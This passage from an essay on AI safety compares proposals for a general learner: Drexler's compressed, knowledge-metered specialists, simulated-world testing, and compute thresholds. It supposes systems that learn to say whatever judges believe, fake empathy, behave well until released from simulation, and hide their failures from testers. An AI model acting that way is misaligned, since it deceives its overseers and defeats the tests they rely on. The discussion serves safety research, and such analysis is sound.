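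A better learner would probably understand people better, and it might need far fewer examples to see what an instruction was meant to achieve. But it could know all about human values without adopting them, just as a skilled fraudster understands what his victims want and still cheats them. Byrnes's example of the ice cream queue shows how this could happen.

Better generalization could even make a system less honest. Suppose human judges reward a system for honest reports, but a false report occasionally fools them and earns a reward. The system could learn the rule "be honest" or the rule "say whatever the judges will believe." The second rule predicts the rewards more accurately, so a better learner might be more likely to find it. Sutskever's idea would work only if the system cared about what its teachers intended, and better learning alone doesn't guarantee that.

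Sutskever would like companies to build an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this may be easier than making it care only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. In his view, human empathy arises because people understand others with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves. Byrnes rejects the idea that empathy appears by default, and points to psychopaths, who can learn to fake it in therapy without coming to care. Patel objected that nearly all sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so people would be a tiny part of what such an AI cared about. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one.

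### A learner that knows only what people teach it

A small starting system could also make AI safer, because its makers could decide what it knows. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He assumes that developers already have an AI system that can improve other AI systems but whose contents nobody understands, and that people will use such systems before they are safe.

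Developers would have this system rewrite an AI to be as small as possible, as measured by its minimum description length (MDL), which is how briefly it can be specified. The smaller AI would still have to be capable of open-ended learning and pass a broad set of tests after studying for them. The rewriting would separate the ability to learn from what the original AI happened to know.

Vocabulary would disappear, for example, because it takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach again. The learner couldn't work it out by reasoning alone, since logic gives no reason to use English rather than Chinese. But a learner can start without a language and still reach a high level, as infants who grow up to be professors show. The learner would also lose history, most of biology and facts such as the mass of the electron. Drexler argues that it would lose detailed plans for the outside world too,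 because they depend on such facts.

Developers would then teach separate copies only what each one needed for its work, and record what they taught it. They could also return a copy to a saved state after every task, so that it never accumulated knowledge about its users. Drexler calls these measures knowledge metering and checkpoint/restart.

In his main example, several specialists design machines together. One talks to the customer, and another turns the request into a formal physical description. Others propose designs and test them in simulation, and a catalogue stores the best results. The engineering specialists don't need to know the customer's language or anything about politics. The catalogue lets the whole system learn from experience, but only about engineering.

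Drexler distinguishes superhuman learning from superhuman competence, much as Sutskever does with his example of a 15-year-old. If researchers discovered a small learner directly, they could skip the rewriting and use the seed itself. Pretrained language models are harder to use this way because their ability to learn is mixed with an enormous amount of knowledge about people.

Drexler acknowledges that a clever system may infer things nobody taught it. A system specialised in aircraft, for instance, needs to know about air and gravity, and could deduce a good deal about the planet from them. He also warns that people could combine safe specialised systems into a dangerous whole. His methods therefore can't ensure safety by themselves, though he thinks they could widen the range of uses that people can recognise as safe.

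Another weakness is that a short description can still contain a bad goal. Compression would remove a detailed plan to seize a power station, but a general drive to gain reward or resources takes little space. Compression might also remove good drives. If compassion takes a hundred lines of code and none of the tests require it, the smallest system that passes them will omit those lines. Developers would have to specify the drives they wanted and test for them, which brings back the problem that Byrnes says nobody has solved.

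Developers would also face commercial pressure to drop the restrictions. A system that forgets everything after each task lacks the continual learning that makes Sutskever's proposal attractive, and a competitor whose system remembered would have a better product. Drexler's methods are more practical for customers who want answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs. He hopes people could use such answers to work on controlling superintelligence.

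### Watching the learner in a simulated world

Silver's approach lets developers control the environment the system learns in as well as what it is taught. Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system would learn even basic movements from its own experience. They work for Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company.

If that experience took place in a simulation, researchers could watch how agents behaved before any acted in the real world. They could put a strong agent among weaker ones and see whether it helped or exploited them. They could also repeat a situation thousands of times with different reward functions, and a disastrous result would harm nobody. An agent trained only in a world like XLand would also start out knowing nothing about people, money or computer networks, which is the kind of ignorance Drexler wants.

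This would be a good way to find reward functions that fail quickly and visibly, but it is less useful for confirming that one is safe. An agent may treat simulated creatures well only because doing so earns reward in that world. XLand resets between attempts, so nothing an agent does there is permanent, whereas Byrnes worries most about actions that nobody can undo. A capable agent might also notice that its world was artificial and behave well until its developers released it.

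The agent's ignorance wouldn't protect people for long either, because it would have to learn about the real world and the people in it to cure diseases or run a power grid. It wouldn't have learned ordinary habits from human writing, so its good behaviour would then depend on what its rewards had taught it to want. Simulated tests are still worth preparing, and Byrnes himself wants researchers to work out how to test such systems in isolation before the new method looks important.

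### If the jump takes years

How much early release helps depends most on how fast the learner improves. If it took five years to go from useful to superhuman, people would have time to use it, find its failures and correct them, as they did with aeroplanes. Competitors would also have time to catch up, so one system would be less likely to gain an overwhelming advantage. If the learner took only two weeks, hardly anyone outside the company would see the early versions.

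Whether compute thresholds cover the learner depends on how much computation it needs, not on how fast it improves. If Greenblatt is right that the first version will be inefficient and might take 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be ten times the European threshold and equal to California's. Governments could then lower the thresholds as the method became more efficient. A learner that needed only 10²³ FLOP would fall below both thresholds even if it improved slowly, though regulators would have more time to notice what it could do.

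More time might also let people use early versions for safety research. Byrnes doubts there would be time for this, because he thinks any system of the new kind that could help with alignment would find it even easier to invent superintelligence. A slower transition would weaken that objection, but a system with bad goals would still care only about whether its answer impressed people, not whether it solved the problem. Byrnes notes that incorrect ideas about alignment have often impressed people.

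A test on a continual learner's first day would miss what it learned later, whether it learned quickly or slowly. If it learned slowly, testers could repeat the test every few months and still have time to react.

Byrnes's argument about goals doesn't depend on a fast jump. A reward function that teaches a system not to get caught is just as dangerous if the system takes ten years to become superhuman. The extra time would help if researchers could see its early failures, but a system that had learned to hide them could look well behaved throughout. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to start working on the reward function now, by studying how the brain produces compassion, instead of waiting until they have an early version of the learner to experiment on.
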